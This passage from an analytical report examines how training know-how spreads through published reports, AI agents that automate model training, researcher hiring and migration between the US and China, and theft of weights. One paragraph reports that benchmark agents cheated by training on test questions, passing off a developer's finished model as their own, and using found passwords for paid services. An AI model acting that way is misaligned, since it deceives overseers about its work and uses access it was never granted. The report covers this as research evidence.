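Technical reports from the leading Chinese developers, including *Kimi K2*, *DeepSeek-V4* and Z.ai's reports on its GLM models, describe the architecture, the optimiser and the main stages of training in some detail. A competent team could use them to write code that trains a model of the same design, but it could not repeat the original run, because the reports only outline the training data and leave out most of the RL tasks and failed experiments. Hugging Face complains that published reports show only what worked, with "a bit of rosy retrospection".

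Experienced teams also start from published designs, and a newcomer can start from the same ones. According to Hugging Face, Alibaba based its first Qwen models on the architecture of Meta's Llama, and Moonshot based Kimi K2 on DeepSeek-V3. Hugging Face advises teams to change such a design only where a test shows that the change helps.

Hugging Face has written two long guides, one on spreading a training run over many GPUs and one on all of SmolLM3's training. They record much that colleagues usually tell each other, such as which experiments to skip and how the team found its bugs. A small team could use them to train a model of SmolLM3's size, but SmolLM3's run was too small to reveal the faults of the largest clusters. Hugging Face also advises readers to spend a few days trying to adapt an existing open model before they decide to train their own.

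Fully open projects pass on more, though they still work far below the frontier. An outsider with enough GPUs can repeat a whole Olmo run from what Ai2 releases. Even a team with a different recipe can use the logs to check its progress against Ai2's at the same point in training. Hugging Face found its shared-seed bug in a similar way, by comparing SmolLM3 with an older model. Marin, an open project that began at Stanford University, announces its experiments before running them, which leaves a record of the failures too.

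Open software lets people use know-how without understanding it. An engineer can switch on QK-Clip in Nvidia's software without knowing how Moonshot discovered the problem it fixes, but may need to know if it fails on a new architecture. TorchTitan, a newer program from the team behind PyTorch (the most widely used software for building neural networks), is also much simpler than Megatron-LM. It has about 7,000 lines of core code, less than a tenth as many as Megatron-LM, though its users still need to know how to split a model across GPUs.

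Open RL software is also available. One program, Miles, comes with a complete recipe for training a small GLM model to work as a coding agent. In *Singularity-Bench*, Zhou, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) ran this recipe on a public collection of 655 training tasks. So a newcomer can get the RL software for free, but has to find, build or buy most of the tasks.

### Who still publishes

OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size, hardware, data and training method from its 2023 report on the model, and the leading closed companies did not become more open about training in 2025 or 2026. They publish long documents on how they test their models and what risks they find, but a rival could learn little from these about how to train one. For example, OpenAI advertised in July 2026 that its model GPT-5.6 Sol had helped to post-train a smaller one and had saved researchers several weeks, but its 81-page document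 on the models' testing and risks does not mention this work (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*). Meta has become less open, describing Llama 3 in detail in 2024 but releasing Llama 4 in 2025 without a comparable report.

Most of the best open-weight developers kept publishing. The 2026 reports on DeepSeek-V4 and the K2-Horizon models, for example, cover loss spikes as well as successes. These examples aren't systematic, but they suggest that public know-how kept growing while the leading companies contributed less of it. Outsiders therefore learn mostly from developers who are some months behind the frontier, and a few Chinese companies could cut off much of the supply by publishing less.

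The NanoGPT speedrun, a contest among enthusiasts, gives some idea of how much published ideas help. Contestants try to train a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 to a fixed loss as fast as possible on one server with eight GPUs. METR (2026), an American organisation that tests AI systems, took improvements that together had made training 31 times faster and sorted them by where the ideas came from. Ideas imported from elsewhere contributed a factor of 6.7, adapted ideas a factor of 3.0, and ideas the contestants invented a factor of 1.6. On a logarithmic scale, imported ideas account for about 55% of the gain and inventions for about 14%. Most of the useful ideas were already available, but many contestants spent well over a year finding out which ones worked and fitting them together.

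### How an agent gets a recipe to work

An AI agent is a language model connected to a program that lets it act on a computer. The program sends the model the task, the model replies with a command, and the program runs the command and sends back the output. This repeats until the model marks the task as finished or time runs out. An agent can write training code, start a run, read the error message or the log, change the code and try again. It doesn't need an experienced engineer's intuition if it can find the answer by trial and error.

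Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) show this loop in practice in *PostTrainBench*. They gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.5 one H100 GPU and ten hours to improve Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model straight from pre-training, at writing Python functions. Gemma scored 0% on the test at first. The agent searched the web for training examples, wrote a training program, and added a filter to keep the test's own problems out of the data. It then started a training run of two passes through 203,178 examples. The run hit a time limit after nearly six hours, when it was 38% complete.

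The agent cut the data to 20,000 examples and completed a run, but the test program could not load the new model. The agent worked out that a configuration file was missing, downloaded it, and measured a score of 28.7%. With 48 minutes left, it trained again, on 30,000 examples, and the score rose to 37.3%. The agent's model cost $4.62 in fees, and the GPU cost up to about $30.

An experienced engineer would have noticed within minutes that the first run would take about 15 hours. The agent wasted more than half its time on that mistake, but it recovered and fixed the loading error without help.

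### Post-training small models

The full benchmark has 28 such tasks, which pair each of four small models with each of seven tests of mathematics, code, science, writing and other skills. *TrainExplorer* (2026) lists newer results, which show how quickly the agents have improved. The scores are weighted averages, in per cent.

| Model running the agent | Weights | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None (small models before post-training) | – | 7.5 |
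| GLM-5 | Open | 13.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Closed | 23.2 |
| GLM-5.2 | Open | 31.7 |
| Kimi K3 | Open | 32.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | 36.2 |
| GLM-5.2 with *TrainExplorer*'s planning system | Open | 39.0 |
| None (developers' own post-trained versions) | – | 51.1 |

Opus 4.6 had the best score in March 2026. Within months, agents running open-weight models scored higher, though part of the improvement from GLM-5 to GLM-5.2 may have come from running the model in a different program. The lower scores are less impressive than they look, because the small models scored 18.1 without training when their instructions included a few worked examples. An agent could therefore gain many points just by teaching a model the expected format.

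Agents do best on narrow skills. Models trained by an agent using GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 94% on a test of calling other software correctly, compared with 85% for the developers' own versions. In competition mathematics, the agent's models scored 7.5% and the developers' versions 29%. The developers used far more compute but trained their versions for general use, so the comparison favours an agent that has to improve only one skill.

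Two experiments tested whether written know-how helps the agents. *AutoTrainess* (2026) describes workflows that capture people's experience of preparing data, training and evaluating. An agent running GPT-5.4 scored 26.9 with these workflows and 19.0 without them. In the *TrainExplorer* system, an agent first plans by picking methods from a library of more than 300 papers, then changes only one part of the recipe at a time. On one of the four small models, the full system scored 37.8, compared with 32.5 without the planning stage and 34.2 without the rule about single changes. Agents can evidently use more of the public literature if someone organises it for them, and one person's work on this can then help every later user.

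Rank and colleagues caught some agents cheating by training on the test questions, submitting a developer's finished model as their own work, and using passwords they had found for paid services. The benchmark gave these runs the untrained model's score. A small team that did not know what to check could easily believe that its agent had trained an excellent model.

### Repeating and improving pre-training tricks

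Pre-training offers a more direct test of whether an agent can turn a description into working code. In *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, Zhao, Magka and colleagues (2025) gave agents the code for one NanoGPT record and asked them to match the next one. Some agents also got hints, which ranged from an outline of the code to a short paper. The measure was

share of speed-up recovered = (T₁ − A) / (T₁ − T₂)

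T₁ is the old record's training time, T₂ is the new record's, and A is the agent's. If the record fell from ten minutes to eight and the agent reached nine, the agent recovered half of the speed-up.

Across 6,840 runs on 19 records, no type of agent recovered more than 20% of the speed-up on average without hints. The best result with hints was 46%. When an agent had to build on its own earlier code instead of the human record, it recovered about 60% of the first speed-up, 20% of the second and none of the third. Extra documentation for one difficult software feature made the results slightly worse. So in 2025, even a detailed description was often not enough for an agent to reproduce a small piece of training know-how.

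The models in that study are now old. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes two newer agents' work on a version of the contest that counts training steps instead of time. Prime Intellect, an American AI company, let the agents use its idle GPUs for two weeks. In about 10,000 runs, which took about 14,000 GPU-hours, they cut the number of steps to 2,930, compared with 2,990 for the human baseline.

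In a later experiment, *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, Prime Intellect removed internet access and tested 18 models in 153 runs. Each agent started from a recipe that needed 3,290 steps, and the best human claim by then was 2,600. Claude Fable 5 got down to 2,726 steps, closing 82% of the gap. The open-weight Kimi K3 closed 52%, up from 7% for its predecessor, K2.7. Fable 5's best run took nearly nine days on eight GPUs. Prime Intellect gave most models at least three attempts and continued the most promising ones, so these are best results rather than typical ones.

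Almost all the models found similar ideas, and none invented a fundamentally new method. They differed in how well they ran experiments. Weaker models rejected ideas after one unlucky run or because their own code had crashed. Grok 4.5 twice abandoned a useful change because of its own bugs. The best models measured the random variation between runs, repeated close comparisons, and retested failed ideas after the recipe had changed. Researchers need the same judgement to choose a data mix or interpret a list of failed ideas. Agents seem able to acquire some of it, at least where experiments need few resources and have one clear score.

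### Building larger parts of the system

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in April 2026 the company's Claude Mythos Preview made the code that trains a small model run about 52 times faster. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 had made it about 3 times faster. Anthropic gives each new model the same starting code and the same tests of correctness, and estimates that a skilled person would need four to eight hours to make the code 4 times faster. The results are self-reported. According to Prime Intellect, the test runs on ordinary processors instead of GPUs, so the agent doesn't have to deal with the communication between GPUs that slows large runs. Anthropic warns that the speed-up depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is, and that real training would not become 52 times faster. The test is better evidence of rapid progress than of what an agent could save a developer.

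Anthropic also describes a case on a real cluster, where tens of thousands of training jobs began to crash after a routine upgrade. An engineer gave Claude access to the cluster and a little text about the problem. Claude tested one setting at a time, found the debugging option that caused the crashes, and confirmed a fix in about two hours. Anthropic says the work would normally have taken two or three days. Anthropic sells the model and chose this one example, but it shows an agent diagnosing a fault at a scale that few people work at.

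Zhou and colleagues tested whether agents could build whole systems. Their six tasks include pre-training a model, choosing data for a later stage of training, building an RL system, and running 28 models on a cluster. The agents had 4 to 12 hours, between 1 and 16 GPUs, and no internet access. In the pre-training task, an agent started from very basic code and had 12 hours on four GPUs. Its result was compared with that of the published recipe for Ai2's OLMo 2, run in Megatron-LM on the same GPUs for the same time.

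An agent running Claude Opus 5.5 matched or beat the human-built system on all six tasks. It scored 1.25 on the benchmark's combined index, where 1 presumably represents the human-built systems, while the other ten agents averaged 0.60. The best agent using an open-weight model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, did worse than all three agents using closed models but cost only $4.36 to run.

This is the strongest evidence so far that an agent can put together a training system without copying existing code. But the human baselines could have been stronger. Ai2 designed its recipe for a run on trillions of tokens, so a recipe built for 12 hours on four GPUs has an advantage at that scale. Also, none of the tasks involved a run that lasted several weeks or used thousands of GPUs.

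### Open-ended research

Agents have done worse when they had to decide what to test and when to give up. Kirgis and colleagues gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions of two unpublished papers, one on the personas that language models adopt and one on detecting when data have changed. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 for use of the model, and money for GPUs. The original authors then marked the results as if reviewing for a leading AI conference.

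The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments, and fixed most of the technical faults they ran into. When four rented GPU machines kept crashing, for example, one agent found that a system directory was missing. Most of the collaborators Kirgis and colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected an agent to get stuck on errors it could not fix.

The original authors nonetheless rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. They thought the agents' first ideas reasonable and similar to their own, but the agents tested these ideas on small or artificial data sets and dropped them too early. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. AI reviewers repeatedly criticised the drafts, but the agents mostly added caveats instead of changing their approach. Both agents finished with more than half of the $3,000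 unspent. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, made many of the same mistakes on one of the questions.

The sample was only two papers, the reviewers knew that an agent had written the work, and better models have appeared since. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the lead researchers are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. But the experiment found a weakness that single-score tests can miss and that also matters when choosing a training recipe.

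Anthropic's evidence on the same kind of judgement is mixed. It looked at 129 moments when one of its researchers had chosen badly while working with Claude, and asked Mythos Preview what it would have done next. Another Claude model preferred the suggestion to the researcher's choice in 64% of cases. In 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, Claude models suggested something better only about 20% of the time.

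A team following a published recipe mainly needs to get known methods working. That was the part of the job the agents could do in both main runs by Kirgis and colleagues.

### What agents give small and large developers

Agents could give a small group some of the skill of an experienced engineer at very low cost. Kahn (2026) reports in *'The Karpathy Loop'* that agents working for Andrej Karpathy, an independent researcher, ran 700 experiments in two days. Karpathy co-founded OpenAI, so he knew what to ask for and could judge the results. A group without such a person would achieve less with the same agents, but still more than it could alone.

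Companies that sell access to closed models can watch for misuse and restrict what the models do. Kirgis and colleagues report that Anthropic deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research. Fable 5 still led Prime Intellect's contest, so it could evidently still improve the training of a small model. Nobody can add such a limit to an open-weight model that a group already runs on its own machines. Running an open-weight model does not take a large cluster. In Zhou and colleagues' benchmark, agents run GLM-5.3-Flash, which has 320 billion parameters, on four GPUs.

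Open-weight agents are still weaker than the best closed ones, including at training small models from scratch on one GPU (*1GC-7RC*, 2026). But the best open-weight models improved so much during 2026 that this gap offers little lasting protection.

The stronger reason for doubt is that nearly all these tests are small and give quick answers. In *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026), for example, agents choose training data over five rounds of at most 15 million tokens each. Ai2 used about 600 times the combined limit of those rounds for Olmo 3's post-training. In a later report, METR (2026) also warns that agents' contributions are hard to compare with human effort and that public accounts over-represent successes.

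Trial and error becomes expensive on a large cluster. Suppose an agent tries 50 fixes and each needs a ten-minute restart. At $2 per GPU-hour, the restarts cost about $130 on eight GPUs and about $1.7 million on 100,000. When a fault appears only at full scale, an engineer who has seen it before can save far more than an agent's fees.

Large developers also use agents more than anyone else. Anthropic says that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company adopted in May 2026, and that a typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024. It says the second figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Even so, agents probably speed up the leading companies at least as much as their followers, because the leaders have the best models, the most compute for experiments and people who can check the results. A small group could then match an older model more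 easily while falling further behind the frontier.

### What would settle it

A decisive test would measure how well agents replace experience in a long training run. Several teams of competent programmers who had never trained a large model would get the same public reports and the same number of GPUs. Some teams would work without agents, some with open-weight agents and some with the best closed ones. A comparison team would consist of engineers who had trained large models. Each team would try to match Olmo 3's larger model on private tests, without using its weights or training on any other model's outputs.

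Each cluster should have at least 2,000 GPUs, which at Llama 3's failure rate would mean about one interruption a day. The organisers should also plant faults that produce no error message, like the shared seed in SmolLM3. The faults would have to be new, because an agent may have read about the old ones. The main results would be how many teams finished and how many GPU-hours they wasted. If newcomers with open-weight agents did about as well as the experienced team, know-how would no longer be much of a barrier at that scale. If only the teams with closed agents did that well, the companies that sell those agents could still withhold the skill that newcomers lack.

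Twelve teams would need about $33 million of GPU time at Olmo 3's published cost, even if nobody made a mistake. A government could afford that, and could repeat the test on a larger cluster to see whether the agents help less at larger scale. Planting the same faults in short runs on a few hundred GPUs would be much cheaper. It would show whether agents can find the faults when asked to look, but not whether they would notice one unprompted in a run that had seemed healthy for weeks.

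## Hiring researchers and bringing them home

A developer can also hire people who have already trained large models. The British laser builders needed contact with someone who had a working laser, and hiring gives a developer similar contact. How much the developer gains depends on what the new employee can bring from their old job.

### What moves with a person

An experienced researcher knows which experiments are worth running. Someone who has spent two years preparing data at a leading company remembers which sources helped, which ones looked good in small models but failed in larger ones, and roughly how large the gains were. Anyone who had followed Ai2's tests of mathematical data, for example, could probably name most of the sources it kept and might remember how it set up each test.

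Managers know how a successful laboratory divides its compute between experiments and the main run, who may approve a change to the recipe, and when to abandon a run. According to the Vietnamese news site VietTimes, senior researchers who return to China bring experience of organising a laboratory, research methods and professional contacts. The contacts help the new employer decide whom to hire next.

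Researchers who leave lawfully don't take the code, data, logs or checkpoints with them. Their new employer has different chips and software, so the settings they remember may not work there. They also lose the colleagues who knew the rest of the system, as the British scientists did when they left Los Alamos. Detailed knowledge goes out of date quickly, though judgement about how to test a recipe should last longer. If better methods make training three times as efficient each year, a two-year-old recipe needs about nine times as much compute as a current one for the same result.

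The law does little to stop such moves in California, where most of the leading American companies have their headquarters. The state enforces almost no noncompete agreements, which forbid employees to join a competitor. Employees still may not hand over trade secrets, but a court would find it hard to separate these from an employee's general experience. Chinese law lets employers enforce noncompete agreements for up to two years if they compensate the employee.

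Few studies measure what a returning researcher passes on, and the best figures are for science in general. SCCEI's *China’s Scientific Rise Is Increasingly Fueled by Scientists Coming Home*, a Stanford University brief, summarises a 2026 working paper on elite Chinese scientists. When local scientists began working with a returnee, the quality of their papers, measured by citations, rose by about 8% that year and 15% after three years. Even local scientists who never worked with a returnee did better when their institution gained one. Some of the effect may be reputation, because a well-known co-author attracts citations, and institutions that attract returnees may have been improving anyway. But the rise over three years fits the idea that people learn gradually from working together.

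### Where leading researchers work

Most figures on where AI researchers work come from NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference that accepts about a quarter of submitted papers. *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, published by Carnegie Endowment's China centre in September 2026, covers more than 10,000 of the 25,677 authors at the 2025 conference. It treats the country of a person's first degree as their country of origin. The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds* gives the main results to one decimal place.

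| Share of authors | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Working in China | 27.1% | 40.6% |
| Working in the United States | 46.4% | 34.2% |
| With a first degree from China | 46% | 57% |
| Working in China, among those with a first degree from China | 57% | 69% |

The last two rows help explain the first. In 2025, 57% × 69%, or about 39% of all authors, had a Chinese first degree and worked in China. In 2022 the figure was 46% × 57%, or 26%. Roughly half of the increase came from the larger share of Chinese graduates among the authors, and half from more of those graduates working in China. The table doesn't show how many of the graduates working in China had never left and how many had come back.

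It also does not show that researchers were leaving the United States. According to MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023), the previous edition of the study, NeurIPS accepted 2,671 papers in 2022. It accepted 5,823 in 2025. If the number of authors grew in proportion to the number of papers, about 60% more of them worked in the United States in 2025 than in 2022. The US share fell because the number in China grew much faster.

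The 2022 baseline is slightly uncertain. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, give 28% for China and 42% for the United States. On either baseline, China has overtaken the United States.

Sheehan and Zhuang also tracked 100 researchers with Chinese first degrees who were working or studying at American institutions in 2019. In 2025, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had gone to Chinese ones, and three were elsewhere. One of the ten was Yang Zhilin, who earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and returned to found Moonshot AI, the developer of Kimi K2. Two others took leading AI roles at large technology companies, and five became professors at leading Chinese universities. A country can therefore keep most of its foreign researchers and still lose one who founds a major competitor.

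The Economist's *China is winning the AI talent race* found more returns. It traced the education of researchers who presented papers at NeurIPS and counted 28% of the Chinese researchers trained abroad as returnees in 2025, up from 12% in 2019. Both results can be right, because Sheehan and Zhuang followed people already established in America in 2019, whereas The Economist looked at a new set of researchers each time, including many who had graduated recently and had better jobs to return to.

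Senior researchers from leading companies matter more for training know-how, but the only figure for them comes from recruiters. According to AI Directory's *China draws AI researchers back from Silicon Valley*, recruiters told the Financial Times that they had moved more than 30 AI researchers from the United States to China in 12 months, up from low single digits the year before. Recruiters benefit when the market seems busy, and these recruiters could count only the moves they arranged.

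Thirty is a small share of the people who could move. KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics* reports that 38% of top AI researchers at American organisations in 2022 had graduated from Chinese universities, and the Carnegie study found that the share had risen by 4 points since then. If it is now about 42%, some 3,700 researchers with papers at NeurIPS 2025 were graduates of Chinese universities working in the United States, and thirty would be less than 1% of them.

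China attracts very few researchers from elsewhere. The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report, says that a visa for scientists and generous research grants have had little effect. In the Carnegie sample, about 1,800 authors with Chinese first degrees worked abroad, and China's net loss was 1,729. Only about 100 of the more than 4,000 authors in China therefore had first degrees from elsewhere.

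The study also reports that 30 authors with Chinese first degrees worked in the United States for each author with an American first degree who worked in China. In 2022 the ratio was 46 to one. EdexLive's *China struggles to lure foreign AI talent despite incentives* misreads it as 30 Chinese researchers in America for each one who moved back. The ratio doesn't measure how many moved back, because a Chinese graduate who worked in California and then went home would be in neither group.

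All these figures describe people who publish. Leading American companies publish little about how they train their models, so figures based on the conference probably undercount the people with the most relevant experience. The conference also accepts many papers that have nothing to do with training large models. The figures show where China's supply of able researchers comes from, but not how many people in each country have worked on a frontier training run.

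### Three researchers hired from American companies

A few well-known moves show more clearly what companies want from the people they hire. Wu Yonghui joined Google in 2008, worked on search and then on neural networks, and became a vice-president of research at Google DeepMind, where he helped develop its Gemini models. In February 2025 ByteDance put him in charge of Seed, the division that trains its models. According to VietTimes, he helped reorganise the research teams and divide resources between current models and longer-term work.

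Wu could offer ByteDance experience of how a leading laboratory sets its priorities. The company didn't need him to keep a cluster running, because its engineers could already use more than 12,000 GPUs efficiently. ByteDance has released stronger models since he arrived, but so have most of its large competitors, and outsiders can't tell how much he contributed to the improvement.

Yao Shunyu is much younger. He earned a doctorate at Princeton, where he helped invent two widely used methods for AI agents, and joined OpenAI in 2024. Tencent, the Chinese company that owns WeChat, made him its chief AI scientist in December 2025. It soon put him in charge of its AI computing infrastructure and its language models, and in July 2026 it also gave him charge of its image, video and sound models.

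Yao had worked on agents at OpenAI, so Tencent needed other people to work on its training systems. ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026) reports, citing the Chinese outlet Tech Planet, that nearly 70 specialists left ByteDance's Seed within a year and that about 30 of them went to Tencent. They worked on infrastructure, data and computer vision. Another of Yao's senior researchers, Pang Tianyu, left less than nine months after joining from a laboratory in Singapore, and a former head of the image and video models was also leaving. It is too early to judge the new organisation by its models.

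Zhou Hao, who had worked on Gemini at Google DeepMind, joined Alibaba's Qwen team in early 2026. Soon afterwards Qwen's technical leader, Lin Junyang, left to found a company, and so did the head of post-training, Yu Bowen. Zhou reportedly took over post-training. Alibaba, already one of the best open-weight developers, gained one person's experience of Gemini but lost two people who knew how its own models worked. We can't tell from later Qwen models whether the gain or the loss mattered more, because most of the team stayed.

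### Whether a group has to move together

In all three cases a leader joined a company that already had clusters, data and hundreds of engineers. One person may be enough at such a company, because the staff can carry out what the leader decides. A company that has never trained a large model lacks those engineers, and one researcher can't be an expert in data, optimisers, networks and reinforcement learning at once.

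Anthropic is the best-known example of a group of researchers leaving one laboratory to start another. Its founders came from OpenAI, where several of them had worked on GPT-3, and set up the new company in 2021. They had already worked together, and between them they knew most parts of the job. They had to write new code and rent new computers, but within about two years they had raised hundreds of millions of dollars and had a competitive model. A small, well-chosen group can evidently have enough know-how to start a frontier laboratory if it can also raise the money.

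One person's contribution is harder to judge. Luo Fuli helped develop one of DeepSeek's models and moved in November 2025 to Xiaomi, a maker of phones and cars, to lead its MiMo models. In December Xiaomi released a MiMo model with 309 billion parameters. Pre-training and testing a model of that size takes months, so if she arrived in November, the team must have done most of the work without her, though newspaper readers could easily credit her with the model.

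Companies pay highly for experience in training frontier models. According to ChinaTechNews, specialists in pre-training, post-training or infrastructure with three to five years at ByteDance's Seed, DeepSeek or Moonshot now routinely get 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) a year in cash and shares. Senior DeepSeek researchers expect twice as much. Employers want people who have taken a project from start to finish. Some start-ups with a dozen or so core engineers pay as much as the large companies.

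A small firm can therefore afford to hire a few of these people, but it usually doesn't have them train general-purpose models. Most of the former ByteDance leaders who founded companies have instead built products such as agents and video tools. A recruiter told Tech Planet that only about a dozen Chinese companies can sustain heavy spending on pre-training. These founders know people who can train a large model, and some could do much of the work themselves. Their choice suggests that for a small firm with experienced staff, the cost of compute is a bigger obstacle than know-how.

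### How DeepSeek grew its own team

DeepSeek hired hardly anyone from the leading American companies. In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, Zegart and Johnston (2025) traced the people named on DeepSeek's first five papers using OpenAlex, a public catalogue of research that records authors' stated institutions. Of 201 people with a known history, 111 (55%) had listed only Chinese institutions. Forty-nine had listed an American one, and 31 of those had spent just a year in the United States. An update by the Hoover Institution (2026) added two more papers and found almost the same proportion, 145 of 271 people (53.5%), recorded only in China.

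Some errors in the data make DeepSeek's staff look more international than they are. OpenAlex can merge people who have the same name. The American institutions linked to DeepSeek's staff include Pfizer, a children's hospital in Boston and a cancer centre in Texas, which are unlikely places to find its engineers. The study also shows DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, moving back and forth between China and the United States, although by most accounts he has spent his whole career in China. Other errors make the staff look more home-grown. OpenAlex misses any job abroad that produced no publication. DeepSeek's lists of contributors also include people who label data, check compliance or work on the business side, and counting them probably has the same effect.

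The 31 people who appear on all the papers give a better picture of the researchers, because nearly all of them worked on research and engineering. They were also the people who mattered most, and foreign training was more common among them. In the 2026 data, only ten had a purely Chinese record. The original study had histories for 28 of them and found that half of those had spent time abroad, including eight in the United States.

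But most of these researchers had been abroad at universities, which don't have clusters as large as DeepSeek's. They could have learned how to do good research there, but not how to run a 671-billion-parameter model on thousands of GPUs. DeepSeek's staff must have learned most of that by training one model after another, and the company kept them while they did. All four core contributors to its mid-2024 programming model were also core contributors to R1 seven months later. This supports Liang's view that the company's advantage lies in a team that builds up experience together.

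The recruiter quoted by Tech Planet says that core staff still rarely leave DeepSeek, which may be too strong. Luo and Guo Daya were both among the 31. Guo, a core contributor to R1, joined ByteDance in April 2026 to lead a team working on agents. VietTimes reports that Tencent and Alibaba also approached him.

DeepSeek shows that a developer can match the leading models of a few months earlier without hiring from the companies that built them. It had other advantages, including published research, access to many capable graduates, and data-centre experience dating from about 2019. The Gulf states and other smaller countries have far fewer such graduates, so they have to recruit more of their staff from abroad.

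### Meta's new laboratory

Meta is a useful test because, before it hired its new team, it already had plenty of chips, as well as engineers who could keep 100,000 GPUs working. In April 2025 it released Llama 4, which disappointed users and did worse than rivals' models, and it postponed the largest version.

In June 2025 Meta paid about $14 billion for just under half of Scale AI, a data-labelling firm, and put Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, in charge of a new laboratory. Meta then recruited researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Apple. Press reports put a few of the offers above $100 million over several years. The laboratory released its first model, Muse Spark, in April 2026. On many tests it came close to the best models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, though it was weaker at long programming tasks.

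Meta said its new recipe could match Llama 4 Maverick, the larger of the two Llama 4 models it had released, with less than a tenth of the compute. Methods were improving across the field that year, and at the 3.5-fold annual rate that Mertens and colleagues found, a developer that only kept up would have needed about 3.5 times less compute. If Meta's figure is right, the remaining factor of about three (10 / 3.5) could be the part of the gap that the new team closed. Meta measured the saving itself, and no outsider has repeated the test.

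Several other things changed at the same time. Meta raised its capital spending from about $39 billion in 2024 to $72 billion in 2025, rebuilt its training software, gained a close connection with a large data supplier, and gave the new laboratory a chief who reported directly to Mark Zuckerberg. Muse Spark was also a reasoning model, unlike the Llama 4 models it replaced, and DeepSeek had published a working method for training such models in January 2025. The old team might also have caught up with the same money, time and freedom.

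Even so, Meta's case is evidence that chips alone are not enough. Meta probably knew how to run a cluster but lacked a good training recipe or made poor decisions. It could afford to hire new people, and they seem to have helped. But even with its existing engineers and data centres, Meta took about nine months to release a model after setting up the laboratory. A state that hired an equally good team but had to build its first large cluster would need longer.

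### What governments do

Companies arranged and paid for the moves described so far, but governments also try to attract researchers, mostly to universities and public institutes. According to RIETI's *China in Transition*, China has treated recruiting people from overseas as a national strategy since it launched the Thousand Talents Plan in 2008. Beijing, Shanghai and Shenzhen also run their own programmes.

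The offers are generous for a scientist but small compared with what companies pay. VietTimes reports that in 2026 one institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences offered young researchers from overseas a starting salary of 750,000 yuan a year, plus 2 million yuan for housing and settling in. The salary is less than a tenth of what an experienced engineer can earn at a leading AI company. The institute also offered 3 to 9 million yuan to start a research group, which would pay for many small experiments but not a frontier training run. ByteDance is better placed than a state institute to bring home someone like Wu Yonghui.

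Public programmes may begin to gain knowledge before any researcher moves. CSET's *Gao Huajian and the China Talent Returnee Question* finds that the senior scientists it examines had worked with Chinese institutions for years before returning to China, often with posts in both countries. A professor can do this more easily than an OpenAI employee, who can't openly advise a competitor. Companies can also hire researchers without relocating them. PYMNTS's *China Turns to Silicon Valley to Bolster Homegrown AI Firms* relays a 2024 report that ByteDance and Alibaba were expanding their California offices to hire from American rivals.

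American policy may have done more than Chinese grants to keep researchers in China. The Carnegie study gives tighter American visa rules and better jobs at home as likely reasons why more of them stay. Sheehan and Zhuang describe visa delays, searches of electronic devices, and prosecutions of Chinese researchers, many of which collapsed. Most of the researchers in the sample chose where to study or work years ago, so the figures won't reflect the latest changes yet and are little help in judging a visa for young scientists that China introduced in October 2025.

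China has also begun to stop people from leaving. Semafor's *China's AI talent war heats up* reports that Beijing restricts foreign travel by AI staff at Alibaba and DeepSeek, much as it does for academics and nuclear scientists. InfoCom's *Η Κίνα ξεπερνά τις ΗΠΑ στην απασχόληση κορυφαίων ερευνητών AI* (2026) reports that separate rules let the authorities bar citizens who break export controls from leaving for months or years if their actions threaten China's industrial or technological security.

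The Chinese government went as far as ordering Meta to undo its purchase of Manus, a company that makes AI agents. Chinese engineers founded Manus and moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025. Meta agreed to buy it that December, reportedly for more than $2 billion. China's commerce ministry opened a review in January 2026. In March, according to press reports, the authorities told two of the founders not to leave China, and in April the government ordered both companies to undo the deal.

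Manus ran its agents on other companies' models, including Anthropic's, so the sale would have given Meta little knowledge of pre-training. Beijing evidently wanted to keep a promising company and its engineers, regardless of what they knew about training. The order also showed that founders who move their company's headquarters abroad are still within the state's reach if they return to China.

Travel limits can slow the loss of know-how, but they work only on people who are inside the country, and they make it less attractive to come back. A researcher in California with an offer from Alibaba now has to consider that it may become hard to visit family, attend a conference or take another job abroad. Semafor cites Bloomberg's warning that the restrictions could make it harder for Chinese companies to keep their best engineers. American companies can't impose such limits on their staff, and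 a researcher can usually resign and take a job in China.

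## Espionage, stolen files and training on a rival's outputs

When researchers lawfully change jobs, they take only what they remember, but a thief can copy the company's files. The value of the files depends on what they contain and on what the thief already has. A developer can also learn from a rival without taking files, by training its own model on the answers the rival's model gives.

### Weights, code and research records

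A thief who copies the weights has a finished model. A trillion weights at one byte each take up about a terabyte, more than a server with eight 80-gigabyte GPUs can hold in GPU memory, so the thief would need two such servers or one with newer chips. The thief would also need code that matches the model's architecture, which an engineer who has run large open-weight models could probably write if the design is similar to those models. The thief could then use the model, train it further and remove its restrictions, but couldn't work out from the weights how to make the next one, because they don't contain the training data, the training code or the results of failed experiments.

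A stolen model keeps its abilities, but freely available models soon catch up with it. Epoch AI estimates that in early 2026 the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones. Someone who stole the best released model would therefore be about four months ahead of someone who downloaded the best open-weight one. Stealing an unreleased model would give a longer lead.

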